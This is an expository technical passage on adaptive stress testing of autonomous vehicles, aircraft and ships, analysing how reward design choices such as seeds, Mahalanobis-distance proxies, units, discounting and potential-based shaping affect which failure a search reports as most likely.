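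For some problems, researchers can calculate a sufficient weight in advance. *Complexity of Bilevel Linear and Bilevel Pricing Problems* does so for linear programs with whole-number coefficients, using only the coefficients of the objectives and constraints. In the proof, a step in a whole-number direction either leaves the more important objective unchanged or changes it by at least 1. A large enough weight makes that change outweigh the step's effect on the less important objectives.

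Adaptive stress testing has a similar jump, since a run either fails or doesn't. But a black-box simulator provides no coefficients from which to calculate a weight, and the log-likelihood of a failure may have no lower bound. The gap can therefore be checked only after the search has found a failure.

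## Does the match survive randomness and hidden information?

The condition on the reward gap compares single trajectories. A reinforcement learning algorithm instead looks for the policy with the highest expected return, which is an average over all the trajectories the policy can produce. This difference disappears in a deterministic simulator with one fixed starting state, because a policy that always picks the same disturbance in the same situation produces only one trajectory there. Similarly, the overview *Reinforcement Learning* (2024) explains that when transitions are deterministic, planning requires only a fixed sequence of actions for each starting state, and that finding this sequence is a shortest-path problem.

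When transitions are random, finding the single best trajectory is no longer the same as maximizing expected return. In *What type of inference is planning?*, Lázaro-Gredilla, Ku and colleagues (2024) compare several ways of treating planning as probabilistic inference, including a search for the single best trajectory. They conclude that such substitutes for true planning are adequate only when the environment has little randomness. Adaptive stress testing has the reverse problem, because the single trajectory is the goal and expected return is the substitute.

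### Choosing the seeds of a closed simulator

The ACAS X prototype was a sealed binary with hidden state. Lee and colleagues made simulators with hidden state repeatable using what they call a seed-action simulator. Software usually gets its random numbers from a pseudorandom number generator, which turns a starting value, the seed, into a sequence of numbers that look random. The same seed always gives the same sequence. At each step, the solver passes a seed to the simulator, which resets its generator with that seed, draws a disturbance x from p(x | s) and moves to the next state.

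Each seed leads to exactly one next state, so the seeds chosen so far determine the hidden state. The tree search identifies each state by this seed history and returns to an earlier state by resetting the simulator and replaying the seeds. The search also returns its result as a list of seeds, which an engineer can use to reproduce the failure. *Adaptive Sequential Test Planning for Multi-Mechanism Reliability Qualification* (2026) adopts this method to plan reliability tests, using a seed between 0 and 2³² − 1 to select the stress settings at each step.

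With seeds, the expected return again equals the return of a single trajectory, but only among the trajectories that seeds can produce. One seed fixes all the disturbances in a step, which are twelve numbers in the crosswalk scene with two pedestrians. The tree search therefore could not reduce one pedestrian's disturbances without also changing the other's. Koren and colleagues say this is why the pedestrian who was not hit took a less likely path than under deep reinforcement learning, which sets the disturbances separately.

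A rough calculation shows how restrictive the coupling can be. Suppose the simulator takes 32-bit seeds, so there are about 4.3 billion of them. Call a step quiet if every disturbance is within a tenth of a standard deviation of zero. With one pedestrian and six disturbances, about 1,100 seeds give a quiet step. With two pedestrians, the expected number is about 0.0003, so almost certainly none exists. The published results are consistent with this. In the first one-pedestrian scene, the tree search found a collision with a return of −131, which would have been −71 with the sensor noise set to zero.

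### When some randomness stays outside the search

Seeds give full control only if every random process in the simulation uses the generator they reset. Koren and Kochenderfer explicitly require that the solver control all the randomness and that the system under test respond deterministically.

Many simulators are not deterministic. *On Determinism of Game Engines used for Simulation-based Autonomous Vehicle Verification* (2021) found that the driving simulator CARLA produced significantly different runs from the same initial conditions and history of events. According to *Simulator Ensembles for Trustworthy Autonomous Driving Systems Testing* (2025), the sources of such variation are generally unknown and hard to control.

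Valle, Ali and Arrieta (2026), in *Delta Debugging for Cyber-Physical Systems with Flaky Test Executions*, describe three systems in which the same test can pass once and fail the next time. In a lift-dispatching system, the simulator is deterministic but the dispatcher uses a randomised optimisation method. For a wheeled robot, the variation comes mainly from the physics engine, message delays and fluctuating computing times. For a robot arm, it comes from an AI model that turns random noise into movements. An engineer could control the randomness in the dispatcher and the arm by seeding their software, if the owner allows it, but seeding wouldn't remove the timing differences in the wheeled robot's simulation.

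A small example shows how leftover randomness affects the reward. The search chooses one of three disturbances. Disturbance X has a log-likelihood of −2 and causes a failure half the time, depending on a coin toss inside the simulator. Disturbance Y has a log-likelihood of −5 and always causes a failure. Disturbance Z, an ordinary step, has a log-likelihood of about −0.15 and never causes a failure.

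The failing path through X has probability e⁻² × 0.5, or about 0.068, and the path through Y has probability e⁻⁵, or about 0.0067. The most likely failure therefore goes through X, and it is about ten times as likely as the failure through Y. With R_E = 0 and no miss-distance term, the expected return is −2 − α/2 for X, −5 for Y and −0.15 − α for Z.

| Disturbance | Chance of failure | α = 2 | α = 5 | α = 10 |
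|---|---|---|---|---|
| X | 0.5 | −3.00 | −4.50 | −7.00 |
| Y | 1 | −5.00 | −5.00 | −5.00 |
| Z | 0 | −2.15 | −5.15 | −10.15 |
| Highest expected return | | Z | X | Y |

X has the highest expected return only when α is between about 3.7 and 6. Above 6, Y has a higher expected return than X, and the gap grows with α. In a deterministic simulator, a larger penalty never breaks the match, but here it makes the mismatch worse.

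A disturbance with log-likelihood l and failure chance q has an expected return of l − α + q(R_E + α). Because the reward gap, R_E + α, multiplies the failure chance, a large gap means that disturbances are ranked mainly by how reliably they cause a failure, and likelihood matters only when their failure chances are nearly equal. With a gap of 10,000, one extra percentage point of failure chance adds as much to the expected return as 100 units of log-likelihood, so a disturbance with that extra point would rank higher even if it were 10⁴³ times less likely. With an infinite penalty, any disturbance that could end safely has an expected return of −∞, so if no disturbance is certain to cause a failure, they all tie.

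Y is still worth knowing about, since a failure that happens every time is easier to debug. But if the simulator's probabilities are right, about ten out of eleven failures in this example come through X.

The tree search of Lee and colleagues can make the opposite error, because it reports the single run with the highest return. A run through X that happens to fail has a return of −2, so the search would report X even when Y has the better average. The same rule can also favour very improbable failures. Suppose another disturbance has a log-likelihood of −1 and causes a failure once in a million tries. If the search finds that failure, it records a return of −1 and reports it ahead of X. The path's true log-likelihood is about −14.8, but the reward leaves out the one-in-a-million chance of failure.

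If the simulator can report the probability of each state transition, adding its logarithm to the step reward corrects the returns of single runs. The failing run through X then has a return of −2.69, Y's return stays at −5, and the fluke's drops to −14.8. But the averages are still wrong, and Y now overtakes X at an α of about 4.6 instead of 6.

It is better to let the solver control the coin toss as a disturbance with its own probability. X then splits into a failing trajectory and a safe one, each with a log-likelihood of −2.69. The failing trajectory has the highest return for every α above about 2.54.

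When the engineer can't control the randomness, a different objective can help. Lázaro-Gredilla and colleagues use a risk-seeking utility, (1/λ) log E[exp(λ × return)], which approaches the expected return as λ approaches 0. With λ = 1 and an infinite penalty, the utility of X is log(0.5 × e⁻²) = −2.69, which equals the log-likelihood of its failing path, and the utility of Y is still −5. This utility adds up the probabilities of all the failing paths a policy can produce, so it matches the original problem only when there is one such path or one is much more likely than the others.

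### One policy for many starting conditions

An engineer testing a car at a crosswalk wants to test more than one starting position. Koren and Kochenderfer varied five starting conditions: two coordinates of the pedestrian's position, the pedestrian's speed, and the car's position and speed. The car, for instance, started between 26.25 and 43.75 metres from the crosswalk. Splitting each range in two gives 32 combinations, and splitting each in three gives 243. Each combination would need its own solver.

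They instead trained one policy on starting conditions drawn uniformly from the continuous ranges. The policy is a recurrent neural network, which carries memory from one step to the next, and its inputs are the starting conditions and the previous disturbance. In a deterministic simulator, the starting conditions and the history of disturbances determine the current state, so the network doesn't need access to the simulator's internal state.

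The training objective is now the average return over all starts. If the policy can choose its disturbances independently for each start, maximizing the average maximizes the return from every start. The reward then preserves the optimum for each start if the gap exceeds that start's threshold. If the policy cannot represent the best solution for every start, training accepts lower returns from some starts to raise the average.

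Suppose a policy can't tell two equally common starts apart. Disturbance P causes a failure only from the first start and Q only from the second, and both have a log-likelihood of −3. Disturbance R causes a failure from both and has a log-likelihood of −8. With R_E = 0 and no miss-distance term, P and Q each have an average return of −3 − α/2, and R has −8. For any α above 10, the best policy uses R, even though R is not the most likely failure from either start. Not knowing the start has the same effect as the coin toss behind X.

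Even a network that receives the start as an input can choose poor disturbances. Koren and Kochenderfer expected similar starts to need similar disturbances, so the network could apply what it learned from one start to another. That expectation fails where the best failure switches from one kind to another, for example from a pedestrian who speeds up to one who slows down. The ideal disturbances change abruptly at that point, but the network's output changes smoothly, and a blend of the two behaviours may not cause a collision.

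In the experiment, the shared policy found collisions from 25 of the grid's 32 centre points, while recurrent policies trained separately for each point found them from 30. The shared policy's collisions had a better average return (−148 against −236), but the two averages cover different sets of starting points.

The network or its training must have caused the missed collisions, because the reward discourages them. The penalty for a run without a collision is at least 100,000, so missing collisions from 1% of starts lowers the average return by 1,000, far more than the policy could gain by making its other collisions more likely. The separate policies weren't optimal either. The shared policy's best collision from a centre point had a return of −99, while the separate policies' best had −126.

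Comparing failures from different starts also requires the probability of each start, which this reward leaves out. The omission doesn't affect the comparison when all starts are equally likely. If some starts are rarer in traffic, an engineer should add the logarithm of the start's probability to L before calling one failure the most likely overall. A start that is ten times as rare then lowers a failure's total by 2.3 units.

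### Seeing only part of the state

When the simulator is deterministic and the start is fixed, hidden state alone does not change the best sequence of disturbances. But it can prevent a policy that uses only the current observation from producing that sequence. If two moments in a run look identical, such a policy has to treat them the same way, even if the most likely failure needs a swerve at the first and a steady course at the second. Hidden state also matters when the start or the system under test varies from run to run.

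The ship study by Sitorus and colleagues has several of these difficulties. Its simulation links separately built models that exchange inputs and outputs but do not expose their internal states. The policy steers two target ships by choosing the direction and distance of their next waypoints, up to five per ship. It observes positions, headings, speeds and the rudder and throttle commands of the ship under test. Because one observation can correspond to several hidden states, Sitorus and colleagues treat the task as a partially observable Markov decision process, where a good choice depends on the whole history of observations and actions.

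They considered using that history through either the seed replay of Lee and colleagues or a recurrent policy like that of Koren and Kochenderfer. They chose the recurrent policy because replay starts a new search for each situation and leaves no policy to reuse. Each training run started with a case drawn uniformly from a bank of 100 traffic cases. The reward includes extra terms that guide the ships, so the trajectory that maximizes it need not be a most likely failure, even for a single case.

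A fixed bank of 100 cases is easier for the policy than a continuous range of starts, since a large enough network could in principle store a separate solution for each case. The first observation probably also identifies the case, because the cases differ in the ships' positions, courses and speeds. That may be why memory made little difference. The recurrent policy caused a collision in 66.8% of cases on average, and the memoryless policy in 65.2%. These scores appear to come from the training cases, so they are weak evidence of how either policy would perform in new traffic.

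Some cases may contain no reachable failure, which leaves nothing to preserve. Sitorus and colleagues judged that in two of the cases they examined, the target ships could not intercept the ship under test because the targets were too slow, too far away or on routes that did not meet its route. Such a case adds a penalty to the average, but the penalty is harmless as long as the policy can distinguish that case from the others.

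Sitorus and colleagues also replaced the collision avoidance software, which turned the ship to starboard, with a version that turned it to port. The old policy then caused collisions in 19 cases instead of 68, and retraining with one of the two versions picked at random for each run raised the figure to 55. The policy's observations don't include the version, and the two versions behave identically until the ship makes its first avoiding turn. The early waypoints therefore have to work against both versions, as R had to work for both starts. An engineer who wants the most likely failure of one version should give the policy the version as an input, or train it against that version only.

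## What happens when the likelihood term is replaced, rescaled or discounted?

A large enough reward gap ensures that the best trajectory is a failure. The step rewards determine which failure it is, and they must add up to the path log-likelihood for it to be the most likely one. They don't in several of the crosswalk studies, where some researchers replaced the log-probability with a simpler measure of how unusual a disturbance is and some discounted later steps. Even with the log-likelihood unaltered, changing the units from metres to centimetres can reverse the ranking of two failures.

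### Distance instead of probability

The usual replacement is the Mahalanobis distance, M. For a single Gaussian disturbance, M is the number of standard deviations between the disturbance and its mean. If position errors have a standard deviation of 0.1 metres, an error of 0.4 metres has M = 4. When a step has several independent disturbances, with z₁, z₂, …, zₖ as their distances in standard deviations, M combines them as in Pythagoras's theorem:

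M = √(z₁² + z₂² + … + zₖ²)

For correlated disturbances with mean μ and covariance matrix Σ, the general form is M² = (x − μ)ᵀ Σ⁻¹ (x − μ). In either case the log density of a Gaussian is

log p(x) = −½M² + c

where c is the log density at the mean. It depends on the spreads and on the units, but not on x. If the spreads are the same at every step, c is also the same at every step.

A step reward that follows the Gaussian model is therefore −½M², with or without c. *Adaptive Stress Testing with Reward Augmentation for Autonomous Vehicle Validation* (Corso, Du and colleagues, 2019) used −M instead, and described M only as "related to the log probability". Both of its reward variants, one for blame and one for diversity, kept that term. Koren and Kochenderfer also used −M in 2019, as a "proxy for the likelihood". *Adaptive Stress Testing without Domain Heuristics using Go-Explore* (Koren and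 Kochenderfer, 2020) started from a theoretical reward based on the log-probability and switched to −M for practical reasons. In the 2018 crosswalk study, Koren and colleagues used −log(1 + M). The formulation paper by Koren and colleagues recommended a term proportional to the log-probability, but its crosswalk example used M, which is not proportional to the log-probability.

For a single step, choosing between ½M², M and log(1 + M) does not affect the ranking, because all three rise as a disturbance becomes less likely. When the solver adds up several steps, however, changing each term before adding can change which sum is larger, much as the faulty derivation of Lee and colleagues changed one term of a sum and left the other alone.

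### One large push or four small ones

Suppose a failure needs a total push of 4 standard deviations within four steps, and the timing doesn't matter. The search can apply the whole push in one step or 1 standard deviation in each step.

| | Cost under ½M² | Cost under M | Cost under log(1 + M) |
|---|---|---|---|
| One push of 4 | 8 | 4 | 1.61 |
| Four pushes of 1 | 2 | 4 | 2.77 |
| Preferred failure | four pushes | tie | one push |

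Under the Gaussian model, the four small pushes have about 400 times the density of the single large one (e⁶ ≈ 403). A solver that maximises −M scores the two equally, and one that maximises −log(1 + M) should return the single push. A penalty on safe runs cannot correct this, because both trajectories end in failure.

The square penalizes large deviations disproportionately, so dividing a push into parts lowers the total penalty. The logarithm has the opposite effect and favors combining pushes. Under log(1 + M), a single push of 10 standard deviations has a penalty of only 2.40, less than the total for the four small pushes, although its Gaussian density is lower by a factor of about 10²¹.

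One could defend −M by dropping the Gaussian assumption. Up to a constant, −M is the exact log density of a distribution that falls off as e⁻ᴹ, in which large errors are much more common than in a Gaussian. This may be a reasonable model, since real sensors sometimes produce gross errors, but an engineer who uses it should say so and fit it to data. The same defence works less well for −log(1 + M), because the corresponding density, proportional to 1/(1 + M), has an infinite integral unless the disturbances are bounded.

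The proxies do make the reward gap easier to set. An undisturbed step costs nothing and no step earns a positive reward, so a gap larger than the cost of any one known failure is sufficient, as with discrete disturbances. The penalty in the 2018 study easily meets this condition, so the best trajectory under that reward is certainly a collision, though perhaps not the most likely one. (Discounting weakens the penalty, but not by nearly enough to matter here.)

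It is also unclear whether the spreads Koren and colleagues report, 0.01 and 0.1, are standard deviations or variances. They use the symbol σ, which normally means a standard deviation, but call the values diagonal elements of the covariance matrix, which are variances. If 0.1 is a variance, the standard deviation is about 0.32, so a position error of 0.4 metres has M = 1.26 instead of 4, and the penalty ½M² is 0.8 instead of 8. Anyone who reproduces the study has to decide which reading is right before comparing likelihoods.

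### Why the sensor noise came out sparse

In the 2018 study, Koren and colleagues say that the sensor noise in a good solution should be "very sparse", meaning zero at most steps, because the likelihood of the pedestrian's motion dominates that of the noise. The deep reinforcement learning solver found sparse noise, but the tree search left small errors throughout the run, which added up. Setting the noise to zero would have raised the return of the tree search's collision from −38 to −15 in the second scene and from −161 to −104 in the scene with two pedestrians.

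The choice of proxy probably accounts for part of this. Consider a 100-step run with a disturbance of 0.1 standard deviations at each step. Its total penalty is 0.5 under ½M², 10 under M and 9.5 under log(1 + M). Under the Gaussian model, the run is only 1.6 times less likely than one with no disturbance at all. If the log(1 + M) total were treated as a negative log-likelihood, the run would be about 14,000 times less likely. So the "large probability error" that Koren and colleagues attribute to accumulated noise may be much smaller under their own disturbance model. With ½M², the best solution would usually contain a little noise at every step where noise helps, and more where it helps more.

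This is an inference, since Koren and colleagues did not run the search with ½M² for comparison. There is also some evidence against a strong effect. M combines all the disturbances in a step, so noise adds much to M only when the pedestrian is otherwise holding course. In a step that already has M = 2, adding noise of 0.1 raises M only to 2.0025. In the first scene, the deep reinforcement learning solver also produced a smoother path than the tree search did, whereas a reward that favours concentrated pushes might be expected to produce sudden swerves.

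### Metres, centimetres and the length of a run

All the proxies leave out the constant c. This doesn't matter if the trajectories all have the same number of steps, because c adds the same amount to every total. Otherwise it can matter, because each extra step adds another c, and the value of c depends on the unit of measurement.

A position error with a standard deviation of 0.1 metres has a density at zero of about 3.99 per metre, and the logarithm of 3.99 is +1.38. For the same error in centimetres, the standard deviation is 10, the density at zero is about 0.0399 per centimetre, and the logarithm of 0.0399 is −3.22.

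Suppose two collisions need exactly the same disturbances, except that one begins with ten undisturbed steps. The later collision scores 13.8 higher in metres but 32.2 lower in centimetres. In metres, it would still score higher if it needed an additional push of 5.2 standard deviations, which would lower its score by 13.5.

This dependence on units is a defect in the original problem as well as in the reward. When disturbances are continuous and runs can end at different times, "the most likely failure" has no definite meaning until someone fixes the units. A reward that correctly uses log p preserves the optimum of the problem as written, including its dependence on the units.

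The comparison between failures and safe runs has the same weakness, because a safe run lasts until the horizon. In the crosswalk scene, an undisturbed run of 100 steps scored about 636 more than a collision after 40 steps when log densities were computed in metres. In centimetres, an undisturbed step is worth about −17.0 instead of +10.6, so the safe run totals about −1,703 and the collision could reach −681. The collision would then score higher without any penalty on safe runs, provided that its disturbances lowered its total by less than about 1,020. An α that suits one set of units may be far too small in another.

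The published aircraft results compare the densities of encounters with different numbers of steps. Lee and colleagues searched for encounters in which TCAS, the predecessor of ACAS X, fails and ACAS X does not. They describe a near mid-air collision after 43 seconds, with a density of 8.4 × 10⁻⁹, as more likely than one after 41 seconds, with a density of 6.6 × 10⁻¹². The simulation advances one step per second, so the first encounter has two more steps. If the density of each step covers one vertical speed, restating that speed in feet per minute instead of feet per second would divide the density of each step by 60. The two extra steps would then reduce the first encounter's density by a factor of 3,600 relative to the second's. It is currently about 1,270 times higher, so the order would reverse.

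### Comparing failures of different lengths

The simplest remedy is to compare only failures with the same number of steps. The units then cancel, and an engineer can report the most likely failure after 20 steps, after 21 steps and so on. This keeps the original optimization problem unchanged at each length, but it produces a list of failures instead of a single answer, and each length needs enough search effort of its own.

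Another remedy is to divide the range of each disturbance into bins and use the probability of a bin in place of a density. No step can then have a positive reward, but the reward now depends on the bin width, as it previously depended on the unit. With bins 1 centimetre wide, the central bin has a probability of 0.040 and an undisturbed step has a penalty of 3.22, the same as with a density per centimetre. With bins 10 centimetres wide, the penalty is 0.96. Narrower bins penalise long trajectories more heavily because they lower the probability of each step, and long trajectories have more steps.

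Bins make the most sense when the equipment gives them a natural width. In the aircraft simulations, for example, the collision avoidance system receives the other aircraft's altitude in 25-foot increments. An acceleration or a gust of wind may have no natural bin width, so the engineer should check whether different bins change the ranking.

A third option is to divide each density by the highest density available in that state. For a Gaussian, the logarithm of this ratio is −½M², which is 0 for an undisturbed step and negative for any other, whatever the units. This gives the same result as extending every failure to the horizon with undisturbed steps and then comparing densities at equal length.

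| Step term, for a standard deviation of 0.1 m | One undisturbed step | Ten undisturbed steps |
|---|---|---|
| Log density per metre | +1.38 | +13.8 |
| Log density per centimetre | −3.22 | −32.2 |
| Log-probability, bins of 1 cm | −3.22 | −32.2 |
| Log-probability, bins of 10 cm | −0.96 | −9.6 |
| −½M² (ratio to the peak density) | 0 | 0 |
| −M or −log(1 + M) | 0 | 0 |

With the ratio, the best failure is the one that departs least from an undisturbed run, rather than the one with the highest density. This seems the better target for most engineering purposes. The ratio also provides a check on a solver. In the easiest scene of their 2020 study, Koren and Kochenderfer placed the pedestrian so that average behaviour leads to a collision. The best possible return was therefore known to be 0, and they could see how close each solver came to it. This check works with −M and would work equally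 well with −½M², but not with log densities, whose best total depends on the units and on the time of the collision. The scene gives no basis for choosing between the proxies, though, because an undisturbed collision is optimal under all of them.

The ratio has a drawback when the spread depends on the state. Suppose a distracted pedestrian's acceleration has a standard deviation of 0.5 and an attentive pedestrian's has 0.1. The distracted pedestrian's peak density is one fifth of the attentive pedestrian's, because the probability covers a wider range. Dividing by the peak removes this difference, which amounts to a bonus of 1.61 per step for keeping the pedestrian distracted. Over 50 steps the bonus adds up to about 80, enough to determine which failure gets the highest reward. If the spread varies much, bins of a fixed width are safer.

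### Shorter time steps

The number of steps also depends on the simulator's time step. In one of their 2021 experiments, Koren and colleagues ran a coarse simulation with 10 steps of 0.5 seconds and a fine one with 50 steps of 0.1 seconds. To carry a failure from the coarse simulation to the fine one, they repeated each disturbance five times. If both simulations use the same per-step disturbance model, this repetition multiplies the penalty by five under every formula, even though the pedestrian behaves the same way.

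The disturbance model should change too. Five independent accelerations partly cancel, so the pedestrian's velocity varies less over half a second than it would with a single draw. To keep that variation the same, the standard deviation per step must grow by a factor of √5, about 2.24. A push that was 1 standard deviation is then 0.447 standard deviations in each of the five short steps. Its total penalty under ½M² is 5 × ½ × 0.447² = 0.5, the same as before. Under M the penalty rises from 1 to 2.24, and under log(1 + M) from 0.69 to 1.85. Of the three, only ½M² gives a sustained push the same penalty at any step length.

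Koren and Kochenderfer ran into a version of this problem when they halved the time step of a scene and raised its maximum length from 50 to 100 steps. After adjusting for the number of steps, they judged the results of the two versions to be similar.

### Rescaling

Multiplying every log-likelihood by the same positive constant leaves the ranking of failures unchanged but changes how large the reward gap must be. If an engineer multiplies the step rewards in the toy crosswalk by 10, the threshold for α rises from 4.49 to 44.9 (with β = 0), so a penalty of 6 is no longer enough.

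Sitorus and colleagues go further in their rescaling. One term of their reward discourages abrupt changes in the direction from one of a target ship's waypoints to the next. They take the log density of each change under a bell curve centred on zero and cut off at both ends, subtract the log density at the peak, and divide by the difference between the log densities at the peak and at the largest allowed change. The term is then 0 for no change and −1 for the largest.

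For a bell curve, this simplifies to −(change / maximum change)², so a change half as large as the maximum gives −0.25. The standard deviation cancels, so a model in which ships rarely turn gives the same term as one in which they turn often. The term still favours smooth routes, but it doesn't measure how likely a route is.

They then multiply the term by the share of the five available waypoints that the ship has already used. A change therefore has weight 0.2 when the ship has used one waypoint and weight 1 when it has used all five. Unlike a single constant, weights that vary over time can change the ranking of failures, and these weights favour failures with early turns.

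### Discounting

A discount factor γ below 1 has the opposite tendency, because it shrinks the penalty for late disturbances. At γ = 0.99, a reward at step t is multiplied by 0.99ᵗ, so a penalty of 8 at step 60 counts as about 4.4, which is less than a penalty of 5 at step 0. If these penalties are negative log-likelihoods, the solver chooses a failure that is 20 times less likely (e³ ≈ 20). In effect, discounting raises the probability of each disturbance to the power 0.99ᵗ, so a one-in-a-hundred disturbance at step 60 counts as if it had a probability of 8%.

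Lee and colleagues avoided this by setting the discount factor γ to 1, as did Sitorus and colleagues. Both could do so because their runs have a finite number of steps. The crosswalk studies of 2018, 2019 and 2020 used 0.99, and Koren and colleagues changed to 1.0 in 2021. Discounting keeps the return finite when a task has no end, and many implementations of deep reinforcement learning also use it to make training less noisy. Runs in adaptive stress testing end anyway, so only the second benefit applies.

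Discounting does limited damage if no step reward is positive and R_E is 0. Over 100 steps, every penalty keeps at least 37% of its size, so the failure with the best discounted return has an undiscounted total penalty at most 2.7 times the smallest of any failure. Over 50 steps the factor is 1.65. The difference in likelihood can still be large, since a total penalty of 27 instead of 10 means a density lower by a factor of about 24 million.

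Discounting also shrinks the penalty for a safe run. At step 100, a penalty of 10,000 counts as about 3,660, which is still far larger than the penalty for any collision run in the 2018 study. A small α that barely passed the threshold without discounting could fail with discounting.

With discounting, it also matters how much of the reward gap between finding and missing a failure comes from the failure reward R_E and how much from the penalty α. At a discount factor of 0.99, a failure reward of 1,000 is worth 818 at step 20 and 547 at step 60. The earlier failure therefore receives 271 more, which can easily outweigh a lower likelihood. Setting R_E to 0 and putting the whole gap in the penalty avoids this.

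These figures apply to a solver that maximises the discounted return from the start of the run. Policy-gradient methods, such as those in the crosswalk studies, usually discount from each step onwards instead. They still give too little weight to later penalties when choosing each disturbance, but they do not maximise exactly the same return, so the size of the error in those studies is hard to know.

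The effect of discounting also depends on the time step. Koren and Kochenderfer kept γ at 0.99 when they halved the step, so a reward five seconds into the run had a weight of 0.61 in the scene with the longer step and 0.37 in the scene with the shorter one. A γ of about 0.995 for the shorter step would have kept the discount per second the same.

An engineer who has stored the disturbances of every failure can rescore the failures with −½M² and no discount, without rerunning the simulator. This corrects the ranking of the failures the search found, but it cannot recover a more likely failure that the search missed because the proxy or the discount made it score worse.

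## Do hints that guide the search change the answer?

Until a solver finds its first failure, the likelihood term steers it towards uneventful runs. In the toy crosswalk with a finite penalty and no miss-distance term, the uneventful run A has a higher return than the near miss B, so the solver learns to prefer A. Koren and Kochenderfer note that a mature system fails only after a series of unlikely disturbances, so a step reward that favours likely ones may lead the solver away from failures. Researchers call this a hard-exploration problem, because the rewards don't help the solver explore.

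A hint is an extra reward for progress towards a failure. Hints make failures easier to find, but some also change which failure has the highest return.

### Hints at the end and hints along the way

The miss distance in the standard reward is a hint that the solver receives only when a simulation ends without a failure. The return of a failing trajectory is therefore L + R_E for any value of β, so changing β doesn't change how the failures rank against each other.

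Failing trajectories do pay a per-step hint, −ηh(s). If H is the sum of h(s) over the ordinary steps of a run, the return of a failure becomes L + R_E − ηH. Suppose h is the distance between the car and the pedestrian, R_E is 0, and two collisions have these returns:

| | Likelier collision | Rarer collision |
|---|---|---|
| Path log-likelihood L | −5 | −7 |
| Summed distance H | 20 | 5 |
| Return with η = 0 | −5 | −7 |
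| Return with η = 0.1 | −7 | −7.5 |
| Return with η = 0.2 | −9 | −8 |

The rarer collision has a higher reward than the more likely one when −7 − 5η exceeds −5 − 20η, which happens when η is above 2/15, or about 0.133. The solver then selects a failure that is 7.4 times less likely. A larger α can't correct this.

A summed distance also favours early collisions. In the crosswalk scene from Koren and colleagues' 2020 formulation, the car starts 35 metres from the crosswalk. If the distance to the pedestrian shrinks steadily to zero, it averages 17.5 metres, so H is about 525 for a collision after 30 steps and 700 for one after 40. With η = 0.1, the later collision would have to be about 40 million times as likely as the earlier one to have the same return.

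Koren and colleagues leave out both kinds of hint when they argue that their reward leads to the most likely failure. Their conclusion still holds when the miss distance is included, but a per-step hint can make it false.

Positive hints can also make it more rewarding to keep collecting bonuses than to reach the goal. In a 1998 experiment, Randløv and Alstrøm rewarded a learner for riding a bicycle towards a goal, and it learned to ride in loops and collect the reward repeatedly. The same problem could arise in the crosswalk example if the pedestrian earned a bonus of 1 for every step spent within two metres of the car. A collision at step 40 would end the run, but a pedestrian who stayed beside the car without touching it could collect up to 60 more by step 100.

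### Hints that cancel out

Ng, Harada and Russell (1999), in *Policy Invariance Under Reward Transformations*, traced such "bugs" to hints that lack a particular form. Their method starts from a potential Φ(s), a number that expresses how promising each state is. For a move from state s to state s′, the hint is

γΦ(s′) − Φ(s)

Without discounting, γ is 1 and the hints along a trajectory add up to

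[Φ(s₁) − Φ(s₀)] + [Φ(s₂) − Φ(s₁)] + … + [Φ(sₙ) − Φ(sₙ₋₁)] = Φ(sₙ) − Φ(s₀)

Each potential between the first and the last is added once and subtracted once, so only those two remain. This is a telescoping sum. A bicycle that rides in a circle gains nothing overall from such hints, because it loses as much reward moving away from the goal as it gains moving toward it.

With discounting, the hints sum to γⁿΦ(sₙ) − Φ(s₀). Bahrpeyma (2026) explains in *A Unified Framework for Dynamic Reward Shaping in Reinforcement Learning* that the first term goes to zero if the task never ends, γ is below 1 and the potential is bounded. The hints then add the same constant to every return from a given start, so they cannot change which policy is best. Ng and colleagues also proved that any other kind of added reward may change the best policy, unless one assumes more about the task.

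Simulations in adaptive stress testing end, so Φ(sₙ) remains in the sum. *Potential-Based Intrinsic Motivation* (2024) identifies why this is a problem: the agent's actions influence which state a run ends in, and therefore the total of the hints. Grzes (2017), in *Reward Shaping in Episodic Reinforcement Learning*, solved it by requiring every terminal state to have a potential of zero. *Improving the Effectiveness of Potential-Based Reward Shaping in Reinforcement Learning* (2025) gives the intuition that the learner receives a state's potential on arrival and returns it on the next move, so it cannot return the potential of the last state.

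For stress testing, this condition is stricter than necessary. *Exploiting Multiple Abstractions in Episodic RL via Reward Shaping* (2023) notes that when only the goal earns a reward, a potential of zero at the end gives all trajectories that miss the goal the same return. In the toy crosswalk, that would cancel the advantage that the miss distance gives B over A. Stress testing only needs all failures to end with the same potential. Safe runs may end with different potentials, as long as none earns a higher return than the most likely failure.

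### The miss distance as a potential

The standard miss-distance penalty turns out to be a sum of such hints. Let d(s) be the distance from failure in state s, with d = 0 for every failure, and let Φ(s) = −βd(s). Without discounting, the hint for one step is β[d(s) − d(s′)], which pays the solver for approaching a failure and charges it equally for retreating. Over a whole run, the hints add up to

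βd(s₀) − βd(sₙ)

The step-by-step hints sum to βd(s₀) for a failure, where d(sₙ) is 0, and to βd(s₀) minus the usual penalty βd(sₙ) for a safe run. Since βd(s₀) is the same for all runs from one start, an engineer can replace the penalty at the end with these hints without changing the ranking of trajectories.

The table shows the arithmetic for β = 1 and two runs that start 10 metres from a collision.

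| Run | Distances (m) | Hints | Sum |
|---|---|---|---|
| Collision | 10, 6, 3, 0 | 4 + 3 + 3 | 10 |
| Safe run | 10, 8, 5, 3 | 2 + 3 + 2 | 7 |
| Safe run, with a final potential of zero | 10, 8, 5, 3 | 2 + 3 + 5 | 10 |

The safe run receives 3 less reward than the collision, a difference equal to the safe run's miss distance. Under the stricter condition, the last step would add the 3 back.

The derivation holds only if d is zero for every failure. A near mid-air collision can occur at any horizontal separation up to 500 feet. If d were the raw separation, a failure at 400 feet would receive 300β less than one at 100 feet, and the solver would start to favor severe failures over likely ones. Defining d as the distance to the edge of E, and as zero inside E, avoids this problem.

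In the aircraft studies, the miss distance is the smallest separation during the whole run, not the separation at its end. The potential can then use the smallest separation so far, provided that the simulation records it as part of the state, and the sum telescopes in the same way.

If the solver discounts rewards with γ = 0.99, an easy mistake is to write the hint as Φ(s′) − Φ(s), without the γ. The intermediate potentials then no longer cancel, and they leave a discounted per-step distance penalty with η = (1 − γ)β, or 0.01β. With the first crosswalk study's β of 1,000, η would be 10, which is 75 times the value at which the two collisions above swapped order.

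Step-by-step hints don't help every solver. The tree search of Lee and colleagues scores a choice by the total reward from that point to the end of the run. From state s onwards, the hints add up to Φ(sₙ) − Φ(s), and Φ(s) is the same for every choice available in s. Penalizing the miss distance once, at the end of the run, therefore gives the tree search the same guidance.

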